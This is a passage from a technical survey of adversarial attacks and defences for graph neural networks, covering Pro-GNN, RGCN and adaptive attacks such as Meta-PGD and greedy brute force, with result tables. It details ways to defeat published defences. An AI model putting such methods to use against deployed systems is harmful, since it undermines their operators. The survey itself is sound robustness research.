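- **Closeness.** $\|A' - C\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed changes few edges, so the clean graph should be close to the given one.
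- **Sparsity.** $\|C\|_1$ is the sum of all the edge weights, so this term favours graphs with few edges.
- **Low rank.** $\|C\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. It stands in for the rank, which is hard to minimise directly because it changes in whole steps. In the six-node example, the planted edge raises the nuclear norm from 6 to 7.46.
- **Feature smoothness.** $\mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat{L} X)$ is large if nodes with different features have strong edges between them. $\hat{L}$ is the normalised Laplacian, a matrix computed from $C$.
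- **Classification loss.** $\ell_{\text{train}}$ is the GCN's ordinary training loss on the labelled nodes, computed on the cleaned graph.

The hyperparameters $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms. If $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are too large, the best solution is a graph with no edges.

The smoothness term is easier to understand when written as a sum over pairs of nodes:

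$$\mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat{L} X) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\Big\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\Big\|^2$$

where $x_i$ holds the features of node $i$ and $d_i$ is its total edge weight in $C$. Suppose two linked papers have 20 words and four edges each. Their edge adds 5 to the sum if they share half their words, and 10 if they share none.

Dividing by the degrees makes an edge to a hub add less to the term. If one of two papers with no words in common is a hub with 100 edges, the edge between them adds only 5.2, about as much as the edge between the two similar papers. The term may therefore be less effective against attacks that link their targets to hubs, as L1D-RND does. This is an inference from the formula, and Jin and colleagues did not test such an attack.

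### The updates

Pro-GNN alternates between changing the graph and changing the GCN, because changing both at the same time is difficult. It starts with the attacked graph as $C$ and random GCN weights, then repeats these steps.

1. Take a gradient step on $C$ that lowers the closeness, smoothness and classification terms together.
2. Split $C$ into its singular values and their patterns. Subtract a threshold from every singular value, set any that would become negative to zero, and put the matrix back together.
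3. Move every entry of $C$ towards zero by a second threshold, stopping at zero.
4. Average $C$ with its transpose to make it symmetric, and clamp every entry to between 0 and 1.
5. Train the GCN on the new graph for a few steps.

The sparsity and low-rank terms need their own steps because neither is differentiable everywhere. The threshold is the learning rate for $C$ multiplied by $\beta$ in step 2 and by $\alpha$ in step 3.

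If the singular values are 4, 1.2 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, step 2 turns them into 3.5, 0.7 and 0. The strongest pattern shrinks by an eighth, and the weakest disappears.

In the six-node graph, a threshold of 0.75 removes both small singular values. The weight of the planted edge falls from 1 to 0.46, while the genuine edges within each group keep weights of 0.72 to 0.76. The step also creates weights of up to about 0.18 between nodes that had no edge before. Step 3, with a threshold of 0.2, removes these weights and leaves the planted edge at 0.26 and the genuine ones at 0.52 to 0.56. Pro-GNN spreads such changes over many rounds, and the closeness term keeps pulling the weights back towards the given graph.

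### The original experiments

Jin and colleagues used Cora, Citeseer, PolBlogs and PubMed, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They ran every attack before training and averaged the results of ten runs. The table gives percentage accuracy after Metattack changed 0%, 5% or 25% of the edges. The "No smoothness" column is Pro-GNN without the feature smoothness term. Only this version works on PolBlogs, because that dataset has no node features.

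| Graph | Edges changed | GCN | RGCN | No smoothness | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0% | 83.5 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| Cora | 5% | 76.6 | 77.4 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Cora | 25% | 47.5 | 50.5 | 56.5 | 69.7 |
| Citeseer | 0% | 72.0 | 71.2 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Citeseer | 5% | 70.9 | 70.5 | 73.1 | 72.9 |
| Citeseer | 25% | 56.9 | 55.4 | 66.4 | 69.0 |
| PolBlogs | 0% | 95.7 | 95.2 | 93.2 | – |
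| PolBlogs | 5% | 73.1 | 74.3 | 93.3 | – |
| PolBlogs | 25% | 49.2 | 56.0 | 63.2 | – |
| PubMed | 0% | 87.2 | 86.2 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| PubMed | 5% | 83.1 | 81.1 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| PubMed | 25% | 75.5 | 68.0 | 86.7 | 86.8 |

Pro-GNN was far more accurate than the GCN under attack, although it had almost no advantage on the clean graphs. RGCN did much worse here than in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. It was only slightly ahead of the GCN on Cora and 7.5 percentage points behind it on PubMed at the largest budget. Jin and colleagues tuned RGCN's layer size and left the GCN at its default settings, so tuning can't explain why RGCN fell behind.

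With 25% of edges changed, a model that ignores all edges was 62.1% accurate on Cora, 63.8% on Citeseer and 84.1% on PubMed, so the GCN would have done better without the graph. Pro-GNN beat the edge-free model by 7.6 points on Cora but by less than 3 on PubMed, where most of its lead over the GCN could have come from relying less on the edges.

Jin and colleagues also found that planted edges had much smaller weights than genuine ones in the cleaned PubMed and PolBlogs graphs. This is more direct evidence than Zhu and colleagues offered for RGCN, because it compares planted and genuine edges in the same graph.

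To test Pro-GNN against Nettack, Jin and colleagues chose targets the same way as Zhu and colleagues and allowed the attack one to five edges per target. Pro-GNN was the most accurate model in most cases. On Citeseer with five edges per target, it beat the GCN by 23 points and the other defences by 11. In a third test, Jin and colleagues added random edges, up to as many as the graph originally had, and Pro-GNN was again the most accurate throughout. They plotted most of these results without giving exact figures.

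"Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks" concluded that Pro-GNN can "defend various types of adversarial attacks", but its tests, like the original tests of RGCN, used transfer attacks and random edits, not attacks aimed at the defence. An attacker who knew Pro-GNN could look for edges that do damage without raising the rank of the adjacency matrix much or linking very different papers.

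### Which parts of Pro-GNN matter?

The feature smoothness term made little difference when few edges were changed. With 5% of edges changed, Pro-GNN was slightly more accurate without it on all three citation graphs. With 25% changed, removing it lowered accuracy by 13 points on Cora and 2.6 on Citeseer, but barely changed it on PubMed.

When Jin and colleagues used one term at a time, the low-rank term worked best. In the full model on Cora, with 10% of edges changed, including this term with a good weight $\beta$ raised accuracy by more than 10 points. Sparsity alone helped little unless the attack was large, and the classification loss alone helped only when the attack was small.

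They also tested a two-stage version on Cora, which cleans the graph first and trains the GCN afterwards.

| Edges changed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 70.6 |
| Joint learning | 83.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 76.4 | 73.3 | 69.7 |

Joint learning raised accuracy by almost 10 points on the clean graph but gave no improvement at attack budgets of 20% or more. The two-stage version had nearly the same accuracy at every budget, which suggests that its cleaning removed useful edges along with those the attack had added. The labels seem to help Pro-GNN mainly by keeping it from removing genuine edges.

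### Does the repair work against simple attacks?

In *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran Pro-GNN again while testing their own defence, KCES. Their tests included the simple attack DICE and a random attack that adds and deletes edges. All the attacks changed the graph before training and could change up to 25% of the edges, except Nettack, which changed the edges of well-connected targets. The table shows percentage accuracy.

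| Graph | Attack | GCN | RGCN | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | None | 83.7 | 82.9 | 85.2 |
| Cora | Random | 77.6 | 74.6 | 79.6 |
| Cora | DICE | 76.2 | 73.6 | 76.0 |
| Cora | Nettack | 57.8 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Cora | Metattack | 53.1 | 51.4 | 63.4 |
| PubMed | None | 85.7 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| PubMed | Random | 84.1 | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| PubMed | DICE | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.7 |
| PubMed | Nettack | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
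| PubMed | Metattack | 46.1 | 46.0 | 72.1 |

On these two graphs, Pro-GNN repaired much of the damage from optimised attacks but hardly any from simple ones. On Cora, DICE lowered the GCN's accuracy by 7.5 points and Pro-GNN's by 9.2. This may be because DICE also deletes genuine edges, which are harder to restore than planted edges are to weaken. Pro-GNN was still more accurate under DICE than under Metattack, because simple attacks did much less damage to begin with. The pattern was weaker on Citeseer, where Pro-GNN beat the GCN by 4.4 points under DICE and 8.7 under Metattack.

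Under Metattack, Pro-GNN scored 63.4% on Cora, down from 69.7% in 2020, and 72.1% on PubMed, down from 86.8%. A difference in the attack probably explains much of the gap on PubMed. Jin and colleagues had used an approximate version of Metattack there to save time and memory, and the GCN scored 75.5% under it, compared with 46.1% in the later test.

The much simpler Jaccard filter of Wu and colleagues did better than Pro-GNN against Metattack in Jia and colleagues' tests. It reached 75.3% on Cora and 84.2% on PubMed, although it had been well behind Pro-GNN on Cora in 2020.

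### Why Pro-GNN is slow

Like PGD, Pro-GNN keeps a value for every pair of nodes, so it cannot save memory by storing only the edges. For ogbn-arxiv, which has 169,343 nodes and fewer than 1.2 million edges, its matrix has about 29 billion entries.

Step 2 also requires a new singular value decomposition in every round, and the time for a full decomposition grows with the cube of the number of nodes. One full decomposition for ogbn-arxiv therefore takes about 300,000 times as much computation as one for the 2,485 Cora nodes that Jin and colleagues used.

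Jia and colleagues measured the total time and memory for several defences on PubMed, with 200 rounds of training.

| Model | Time (seconds) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Jaccard filter | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| KCES | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| GCN-SVD | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| RGCN | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Pro-GNN | 7,340 | 17.5 |

A single dense matrix for PubMed takes about 1.6 GB at four bytes per entry, so Pro-GNN used about 11 times that amount. At the same ratio, ogbn-arxiv would need more than a terabyte. Pro-GNN ran out of memory on that graph, while RGCN ran without trouble.

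Other measurements differ widely. In *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks*, Alchihabi, En and Guo (2023) needed 67,050 seconds, or nearly 19 hours, to train Pro-GNN on Cora for 1,000 rounds. Each round took longer than it did for Jia and colleagues on PubMed, which has about eight times as many nodes as Cora, so the hardware or the code must have differed considerably. *β-GNN* (2025) reports almost two days for Squirrel and calls Pro-GNN impractical above about 10,000 nodes.

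### Cheaper ways to repair a graph

One way to save time is to keep the low-rank idea but avoid the repeated decompositions. In *Speedup Robust Graph Structure Learning with Low-Rank Information*, Xu (2021) splits the adjacency matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part, then minimises the rank of the first while suppressing the second. Xu reports robustness comparable to the best existing defences with much less computation.

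Alchihabi and colleagues' method, ELR-GNN, decomposes the attacked graph only once. It keeps the $d$ largest singular values fixed and learns only the patterns that go with them, together with the GCN. The cleaned graph is

$$C = U_d\, \Sigma_d\, U_d^\top$$

where $\Sigma_d$ holds the fixed singular values and $U_d$ has one row of $d$ numbers per node. With $d = 50$, the 2,485 nodes from Cora would need about 124,000 learned numbers instead of 6.2 million. ELR-GNN then deletes all edges with weights below a threshold.

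On Cora this took 119 seconds, about 560 times faster than Pro-GNN. With 25% of edges changed by Metattack, ELR-GNN was also more accurate, at 76.7% compared with 69.7%. But it was less accurate when the graph needed little repair. On the clean graph it reached 80.7%, compared with 83.5% for a GCN and 82.9% for Pro-GNN. It also has no feature smoothness term, and it assumes that an attack does not change the largest singular values.

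According to *GARNET* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022), such methods can harm a clean graph because they typically keep only about 50 singular values. The rank of the clean graph is far higher, so they discard much genuine structure. On Cora, a GCN trained on a low-rank copy of the clean graph became more accurate as the copy kept more singular values. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) raises the same objection and uses a diffusion model to clean the graph without assuming low rank or homophily.

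GARNET, one of the defended models in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, uses the strongest patterns only to place the nodes in a space with a few dozen dimensions. It links each node to its nearest neighbours there, prunes the less important edges, and trains an ordinary graph neural network on the result. The computation required grows almost in proportion to the size of the graph, so GARNET can handle millions of nodes. Unlike Pro-GNN, it does not learn the graph and the network together, so the labels cannot correct mistakes in the new graph. It also relies on the attack leaving the strongest patterns intact.

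Two methods from 2026 also finish their repairs before training. In *Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, Goel and Kanniainen (2026) add edges between nodes with similar features and multiply the weight of each existing edge by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, based on how well its two nodes match. This takes little compute, but a planted edge keeps at least half its weight. After random edges equal to 90% of Cora's edges were added, the method raised a GCN's accuracy from 67.9% to 72.3%, while a defence that learns its repairs reached 74.8%. Goel and Kanniainen tested only random changes, so it is unclear how the method would perform against an optimised attack.

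KCES, the other method, only deletes edges. It first averages the nodes' features over their neighbours and uses the results to cluster the nodes into groups. It then estimates how much removing each edge would change a measure of how hard the groups are to learn from the graph, and deletes the edges with the largest effect. In Jia and colleagues' tests, a GCN trained on the remaining edges was 83.0% accurate on Cora under Metattack and 82.6% under DICE, far ahead of Pro-GNN in both cases. However, KCES ranks edges by the size of the change, whether the measure gets better or worse, so it can delete useful edges. It also cannot restore edges that an attacker has removed.

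General research on learning graph structure has also moved away from learning a separate weight for every pair of nodes. *Informative Graph Structure Learning* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach. A second graph neural network computes a short list of numbers for each node, and the method links each node to the most similar others. This leaves far fewer values to learn, but the resulting graphs can be large. Two such methods were most accurate on Cora when they added 28 and 36 times as many edges as the graph originally had. Han and colleagues reduce the number of edges by choosing neighbours that are similar to the node but not to each other. With half the edges removed, this raised one method's accuracy on Cora from 83.5% to 85.3%, but the method still ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv.

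*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) trains a detector of suspicious edges that can transfer to new graphs, with further training for only a very small part of the model. This reduction in training depends on planted edges looking similar across graphs. β-GNN combines several models in an ensemble instead of repairing the graph. Its computation therefore grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, but it does not produce a cleaned graph that other models could use.

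## Do RGCN and Pro-GNN withstand attacks designed against them?

Neither RGCN nor Pro-GNN is clearly more robust than an undefended GCN against attacks designed to defeat it. Their designers tested them only with random edits and with attacks computed on other models. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked both models directly, along with five other defences, and found all seven less robust than their designers had reported.

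Some defences for image classifiers had already failed against attacks designed for them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images, and Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defences that had worked mainly by making gradients useless to the attacker. Such adaptive attacks then became the standard test for image defences, but not for graph defences.

### Seven defences, four settings

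Mujkanovic and colleagues grouped the 49 defences in their survey by how they work and chose seven that cover the main approaches, usually the most cited of each kind. They chose the seven before running any experiments and reported results for all of them, so they could not select only the defences that proved easy to break.

Besides RGCN and Pro-GNN, the study includes the Jaccard filter, GCN-SVD, GRAND, GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC, which gives a neighbour less weight the further it is from the median of the neighbourhood.

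Mujkanovic and colleagues ran their tests on two graphs, Citeseer and one they call Cora ML. The second appears to be ordinary Cora, because the 2,485 nodes, 5,069 edges and 1,433 features they list match Cora's largest component. They repeated each experiment on five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.

| Setting | Attacks | Largest budget |
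|---|---|---|
| Global, evasion | FGA, PGD | 15% of all edges |
| Global, poisoning | Changes found for evasion, Metattack, Meta-PGD | 15% of all edges |
| Targeted, evasion | FGA, PGD, Nettack, greedy brute force | 200% of the target's degree |
| Targeted, poisoning | Changes found for evasion | 200% of the target's degree |

For the targeted attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues drew 120 targets per split, 20 from each of six degree groups between 1 and 25. The targeted poisoning test is probably the least demanding of the four, because it only reuses changes that worked before retraining. The budget was the only limit on the attacker. They dropped Nettack's degree test, which Zügner and Günnemann had found made little difference to an attack's success.

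### Greedy brute force and Meta-PGD

Two of the attacks in the table were new. Greedy brute force is a targeted attack that requires only the ability to run the victim model many times, without gradients or a surrogate model.

1. List every possible change to a single edge of the target or of one of its neighbours.
2. Try each change separately, run the victim model on the altered graph and record the attack loss.
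3. Keep the change with the highest loss, and stop if the model now misclassifies the target.
4. Otherwise, repeat until the budget runs out.

If the target has four neighbours in a graph of 2,485 nodes, each round takes about 12,400 runs of the model. The method is similar to the exhaustive single-edge test of Chen and colleagues, but it can change more than one edge and also tries the neighbours' edges. It adapts to any defence automatically because it measures how each change affects the defended model's output. In most cases it needed no more changes than any other targeted attack, though PGD and Nettack sometimes needed fewer.

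Meta-PGD is a global poisoning attack that adjusts all the edge changes together, as PGD does, but follows gradients computed through the whole training process, as Metattack does. If $P_t$ is the matrix of changes after $t$ steps, the next step is

$$P_{t+1} = \Pi_\Delta\Big(P_t + \alpha_t\,\nabla_P\,\ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta(A+P_t)}(A+P_t,\,X),\,y\big)\Big)$$

Here $\theta(A+P_t)$ are the weights learned on the altered graph, $\alpha_t$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\Delta$ projects the result back to the budget. The attack therefore trains a new model at every step. At the end, it samples whole changes as PGD does, but draws 100 sets instead of 20.

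Mujkanovic and colleagues found Meta-PGD slightly stronger than Metattack overall, though not in every case. Meta-PGD can stall if all the changes start at zero, so they sometimes started it from changes that had worked against another model.

### What it took to attack each model

An adaptive attack often has to work around parts of the defence that block gradients. While computing the attack, the attacker can switch such a part off or replace it with a smoother version. Mujkanovic and colleagues then tested the resulting graph on the complete defence, so altering the defence during the attack could not make it look weaker than it was.

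RGCN needed almost no such work, because the usual gradient attacks run on it directly. The one adjustment, for poisoning attacks that compute gradients through training, was to raise a small constant $\varepsilon$ from its usual $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ during the attack. The code adds this constant to a variance before taking the square root. At a variance of zero, the slope of $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{\varepsilon})$, so the change lowers it from 5,000 to 5. Slopes as steep as 5,000 can make the gradient of a whole training run unstable.

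Pro-GNN was much harder to attack and took what Mujkanovic and colleagues call "engineering and tinkering". They had to solve several problems.

- **Random seeds.** The changes that PGD found still worked after retraining only if Pro-GNN used the same random seed, the number that determines its starting weights. The attackers therefore trained several copies of the model on the clean graph with different seeds, and each PGD step used one of them at random. This favours changes that work whatever the seed.
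- **The nuclear norm.** They left this term out when training the copies, to save time, and when computing gradients through training, because it is not differentiable everywhere. For the copies, this did not weaken the attack.
- **Stalling.** Meta-PGD soon stopped making progress, so they started it from changes that Meta-PGD had found against a GCN. When PGD failed to reach a high loss, they restarted it from a random point.

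According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, the attack needed all of these measures to succeed. Simply running PGD on Pro-GNN and transferring the result would have made the model appear quite robust.

Other defences fell more quickly. A first working attack took about half an hour for the Jaccard filter and about three days for GCN-SVD.

### One score for all budgets

A defence can perform well at one budget and poorly at another, so Mujkanovic and colleagues summarised each model's results in a single number. They first took the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget. If Metattack leaves a model with 76% accuracy at a budget of 2% and Meta-PGD leaves it with 77%, the value at 2% is 76%. The value can't be higher at 3%, because an attacker with a larger budget can reuse the smaller attack. These values form a curve called the envelope of the strongest attacks.

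For global attacks, the score is the area between this curve and the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network that ignores the edges:

$$\text{RAUC} = \frac{1}{Z}\int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

RAUC stands for relative area under the curve, $c(b)$ is the accuracy on the envelope at budget $b$, and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of the MLP. The area ends at $b_0$, the budget at which $c(b)$ equals $a_{\text{MLP}}$, because beyond it the defender would do better to discard the graph. The constant $Z$ scales the result so that an MLP scores 0 and a model with 100% accuracy scores 1.

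Suppose an MLP is 65% accurate, and a graph neural network's accuracy falls linearly from 85% to 65% as the attack budget rises from 0 to 6%. The area between the two accuracy curves is ½ × 20 × 6 = 60. Perfect accuracy at every budget up to 15% would give an area of 35 × 15 = 525. If that counts as a score of 1, the graph neural network scores 60/525 ≈ 0.11. It would score 0.23 if the attacker needed a budget of 12% to do the same damage.

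For targeted attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues used the ordinary area under the curve, which needed no such cut-off because nearly every target was misclassified within the largest budget.

### The results for RGCN and Pro-GNN

The table shows scores for global attacks on Cora ML. For each setting, it compares attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues designed for a GCN with attacks they designed for the victim model itself. A higher score means a more robust model.

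| Victim | Poisoning, made for GCN | Poisoning, made for victim | Evasion, made for GCN | Evasion, made for victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Both defences seem to help against attacks made for a GCN. In the evasion test, RGCN's score under these attacks is a third higher than the GCN's. But when each model faces an attack designed against it, all three scores are within 0.02 of each other in both the evasion and poisoning tests. Poisoning is the more relevant test for Pro-GNN, because Pro-GNN repairs the graph during training and cannot repair changes made later.

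Across all the defences, scores were on average 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under non-adaptive ones, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The falls in the table are smaller, between 21% and 29%. The baseline for the 40% figure was an attack on a GCN with commonly used settings, whereas the GCN in the table was tuned in the same way as the defences.

Almost half of the defences did worse than the GCN under global attacks, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings. In the evasion test on Cora ML, for example, Soft-Median-GDC scored 0.29 against the attack designed against it. Models that were more accurate on the clean graph also tended to be more robust, so there was no sign of a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

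Mujkanovic and colleagues show the results for targeted attacks only as curves, and conclude from them that most defences gained little or nothing over a GCN. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, give exact figures for a similar test. They used PGD to attack each model directly, without retraining it, and averaged the results over five splits. The table shows the percentage of targets on Cora ML that each model classified correctly. RUNG is Hou and colleagues' own defence.

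| Budget (share of target's degree) | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| RGCN | 84.6 | 46.0 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Pro-GNN | 84.7 | 47.3 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |

A budget of 20%, which is one edge for a node with five neighbours, was enough to mislead all three older models on more than half of the targets. RGCN and Pro-GNN were 5 to 7 percentage points ahead of the GCN at that budget, but the standard deviation between splits was about 10 points, so the lead may be due to chance.

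The results for global attacks varied much less between splits.

| Budget (share of all edges) | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| GCN | 85.0 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 48.4 |
| RGCN | 85.7 | 75.0 | 69.1 | 59.8 | 46.1 |
| Pro-GNN | 85.6 | 76.5 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| RUNG | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 65.1 |

RGCN was slightly less accurate than the GCN at every budget above zero. Pro-GNN had a small but consistent lead, growing from 1.2 points at 5% to 2.9 at 40%. At budgets of 20% or more, however, all three were less accurate than the MLP, so a defender would have got better accuracy by ignoring the graph. Pro-GNN has no lead in the evasion scores of Mujkanovic and colleagues, perhaps because their attack on it was stronger.

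RUNG's results suggest that a defence can survive adaptive attacks better if it judges each edge separately. Hou and colleagues give the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ the weight

$$w_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{y_{ij}} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big)$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the difference between the two nodes' current representations, after dividing each by the square root of its degree. If the difference is $\gamma$ or more, the edge has no influence. With $\gamma = 2$, an edge with a difference of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.5, and one with a difference of 2.5 gets none. The attacker then has to plant edges between similar nodes, which do less damage. RGCN, which weights whole nodes, cannot do this. RUNG still ended up slightly below the MLP at the largest targeted budgets, and the adaptive attacks on it in these tests came from its own designers.

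### Which edges the attackers chose

If a defence blocks a certain kind of edge, an adaptive attacker should switch to another kind. Mujkanovic and colleagues measured the edges that their strongest global attacks added or removed. For each model, the table gives the average degree of the nodes these edges connect, the share of edges between nodes of the same class, the average Jaccard similarity of the two nodes' features, and the share of edges that were deleted.

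| Attack made for | Node degree | Same class | Feature similarity | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.0 | 2.3% | 0.028 | 0.1% |
| RGCN | 1.9 | 1.4% | 0.026 | 0.1% |
| Pro-GNN | 2.0 | 4.3% | 0.032 | 0.6% |
| GNNGuard | 3.2 | 6.8% | 0.095 | 1.2% |
| GCN-SVD | 19.9 | 6.1% | 0.025 | 0.1% |

GNNGuard, which gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, made attackers choose nodes that were more than three times as similar. RGCN barely changed the attackers' choices. The most effective edges against it, as against a GCN, were new links between low-degree nodes of different classes. This agrees with the earlier analysis, which found that RGCN's variance does not measure whether a neighbour fits in.

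Pro-GNN changed the attackers' choices only slightly. Its feature smoothness term should penalise links between dissimilar papers, yet the strongest attacks still added them. The attackers also didn't need to link to hubs, although an edge to a hub adds less to that term.

The attacks on GCN-SVD did use hubs. Mujkanovic and colleagues noticed that each of the strong patterns it keeps is concentrated on a few nodes, most likely hubs. They used this to estimate how much of a new edge would survive the cleaning. If $v_1, \dots, v_r$ are the patterns that GCN-SVD keeps, written as eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix, the estimate for an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

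$$W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}, \qquad P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top$$

An attack that took these weights into account cut GCN-SVD's accuracy on Cora ML to below 24% at a budget of 2%.

This may also be relevant to simple attacks. L1D-RND, which links its targets to hubs, beat random edits by one of its larger margins when used against GARNET, another defence that relies on the strongest patterns. The two results may have the same cause, but no experiment has tested this directly.

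### Do attacks always raise the rank?

Pro-GNN's low-rank term is based on the observation that Metattack raises the rank of the adjacency matrix, and Jin and colleagues also describe Nettack as a "high-rank attack". But neither attack was designed to avoid raising the rank.

Mujkanovic and colleagues compared the singular values of the two graphs before and after changing 7.5% of the edges. They call the large singular values, which belong to the strong patterns, the low-frequency part of the spectrum. Attacks on GCN-SVD changed the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than attacks on a GCN did. This is expected if the attacker knows that the defence will discard the weak patterns.

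More surprisingly, some effective attacks on an undefended GCN also changed the low-frequency part, even though there was no low-rank defence to evade. Mujkanovic and colleagues cite the FGA and PGD attacks on both graphs as examples. Pro-GNN's repair barely shrinks the strong patterns, so damage to them would mostly remain.

The low-rank term can still help despite this finding. It improved accuracy against Metattack in Jin and colleagues' tests, and the examples from FGA and PGD, unlike Metattack, do not involve gradients through training. But low rank is not a reliable sign of a clean graph, and a defender who sees only the attacked graph cannot tell whether its large singular values have changed.

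### Attacks made for Pro-GNN work on other models

Mujkanovic and colleagues also applied every global attack made for one model to the other seven. Averaging their published scores for Cora ML shows how well each model's attacks transferred. Lower scores mean stronger attacks.

| Attack made for | Average score of other models, poisoning | Average score of other models, evasion |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.18 | 0.33 |
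| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| GNNGuard | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| GCN-SVD | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Poisoning attacks designed against Pro-GNN transferred best, and those designed against RGCN also transferred better than those designed against a GCN. Choosing the more damaging of the Pro-GNN and RGCN attacks was nearly the strongest option among all pairs of models. Evasion attacks designed against either model transferred no better than those designed against a GCN.

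The attack designed for Pro-GNN damaged the GCN more than the attack designed for the GCN did, lowering its score to 0.10 instead of 0.12. This is possibly because Meta-PGD started from its solution for the GCN and then searched further. If so, the attack transfers well because it is stronger in general, and the result is weak evidence of any weaknesses particular to Pro-GNN.

Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a quick test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust, but one that passes may still be weak. For example, GCN-SVD's score never fell below 0.14 under poisoning attacks made for other models, which would make it look about as robust as the rest. An attack designed against GCN-SVD lowered its score to 0.02.

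### Upper and lower bounds

Testing a model against an attack gives only an upper bound on its robustness, because a better attack might do more damage. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no attack within the budget can change a given prediction. Suppose a model is tested on 100 nodes. If certificates cover 40 correct predictions and the best known attack leaves 60 nodes correctly classified, the worst possible attack would leave between 40 and 60 correctly classified.

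The scores for the GCN, RGCN and Pro-GNN are all upper bounds on robustness, so equal scores don't prove that the models are equally robust. If the GCN's score overstated its robustness by much more than RGCN's did, RGCN would be the better model. Mujkanovic and colleagues think it more likely that the defences' scores are the more overstated ones. Many researchers have spent years developing attacks on GCNs, but Mujkanovic and colleagues had to design most of the attacks on defences themselves, so those attacks can probably be improved more. The transfer from Pro-GNN to the GCN shows that even the GCN's bound was not tight.

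They also argue that whoever proposes a defence should bear the burden of proof. Adaptive attacks removed the measured advantage of RGCN and Pro-GNN, so on that view the models' designers would have to show that some of it remains.

### What if the attacker doesn't know the model?

Mujkanovic and colleagues concede that real attackers rarely know everything about a model, but argue that a model that withstands a fully informed attacker is less likely to have weaknesses that a less informed attacker could find.

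The table uses their own figures to compare each model's score on Cora ML under the most damaging global attack designed against any other model with its score under the attack designed against the model itself.

| Victim | Poisoning, other model | Poisoning, own | Evasion, other model | Evasion, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| RGCN | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

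Knowing the victim model hardly helped poisoning attackers. An attack designed against Pro-GNN damaged RGCN almost as much as one designed with full knowledge of RGCN. Keeping the defence secret would therefore offer little protection against an attacker with a good surrogate model, though all these attackers knew the graph and the data.

Knowing the victim made more difference for evasion, but this was equally true when the victim was a GCN. When no attacker had prepared for the victim, the GCN scored 0.26, close to RGCN's 0.28 and Pro-GNN's 0.27. Much of the advantage that the two defences show in ordinary transfer tests may therefore come from the choice of surrogate. These tests usually compute the attack on a GCN, so the GCN faces an attack made for its own kind of model and the defences do not. The defences keep their advantage as long as attackers use GCN surrogates, but would lose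 it if attackers switched to another model.

An attacker might also change the nodes' features, which neither RGCN nor Pro-GNN was designed to resist. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derive the best such attack on a GCN without its non-linear functions. If $\gamma$ limits the total squared size of the changes, the best change to the feature matrix is

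$$\Delta X = \sqrt{\gamma}\; u\, w_1^\top, \qquad u_i = \sqrt{\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}}$$

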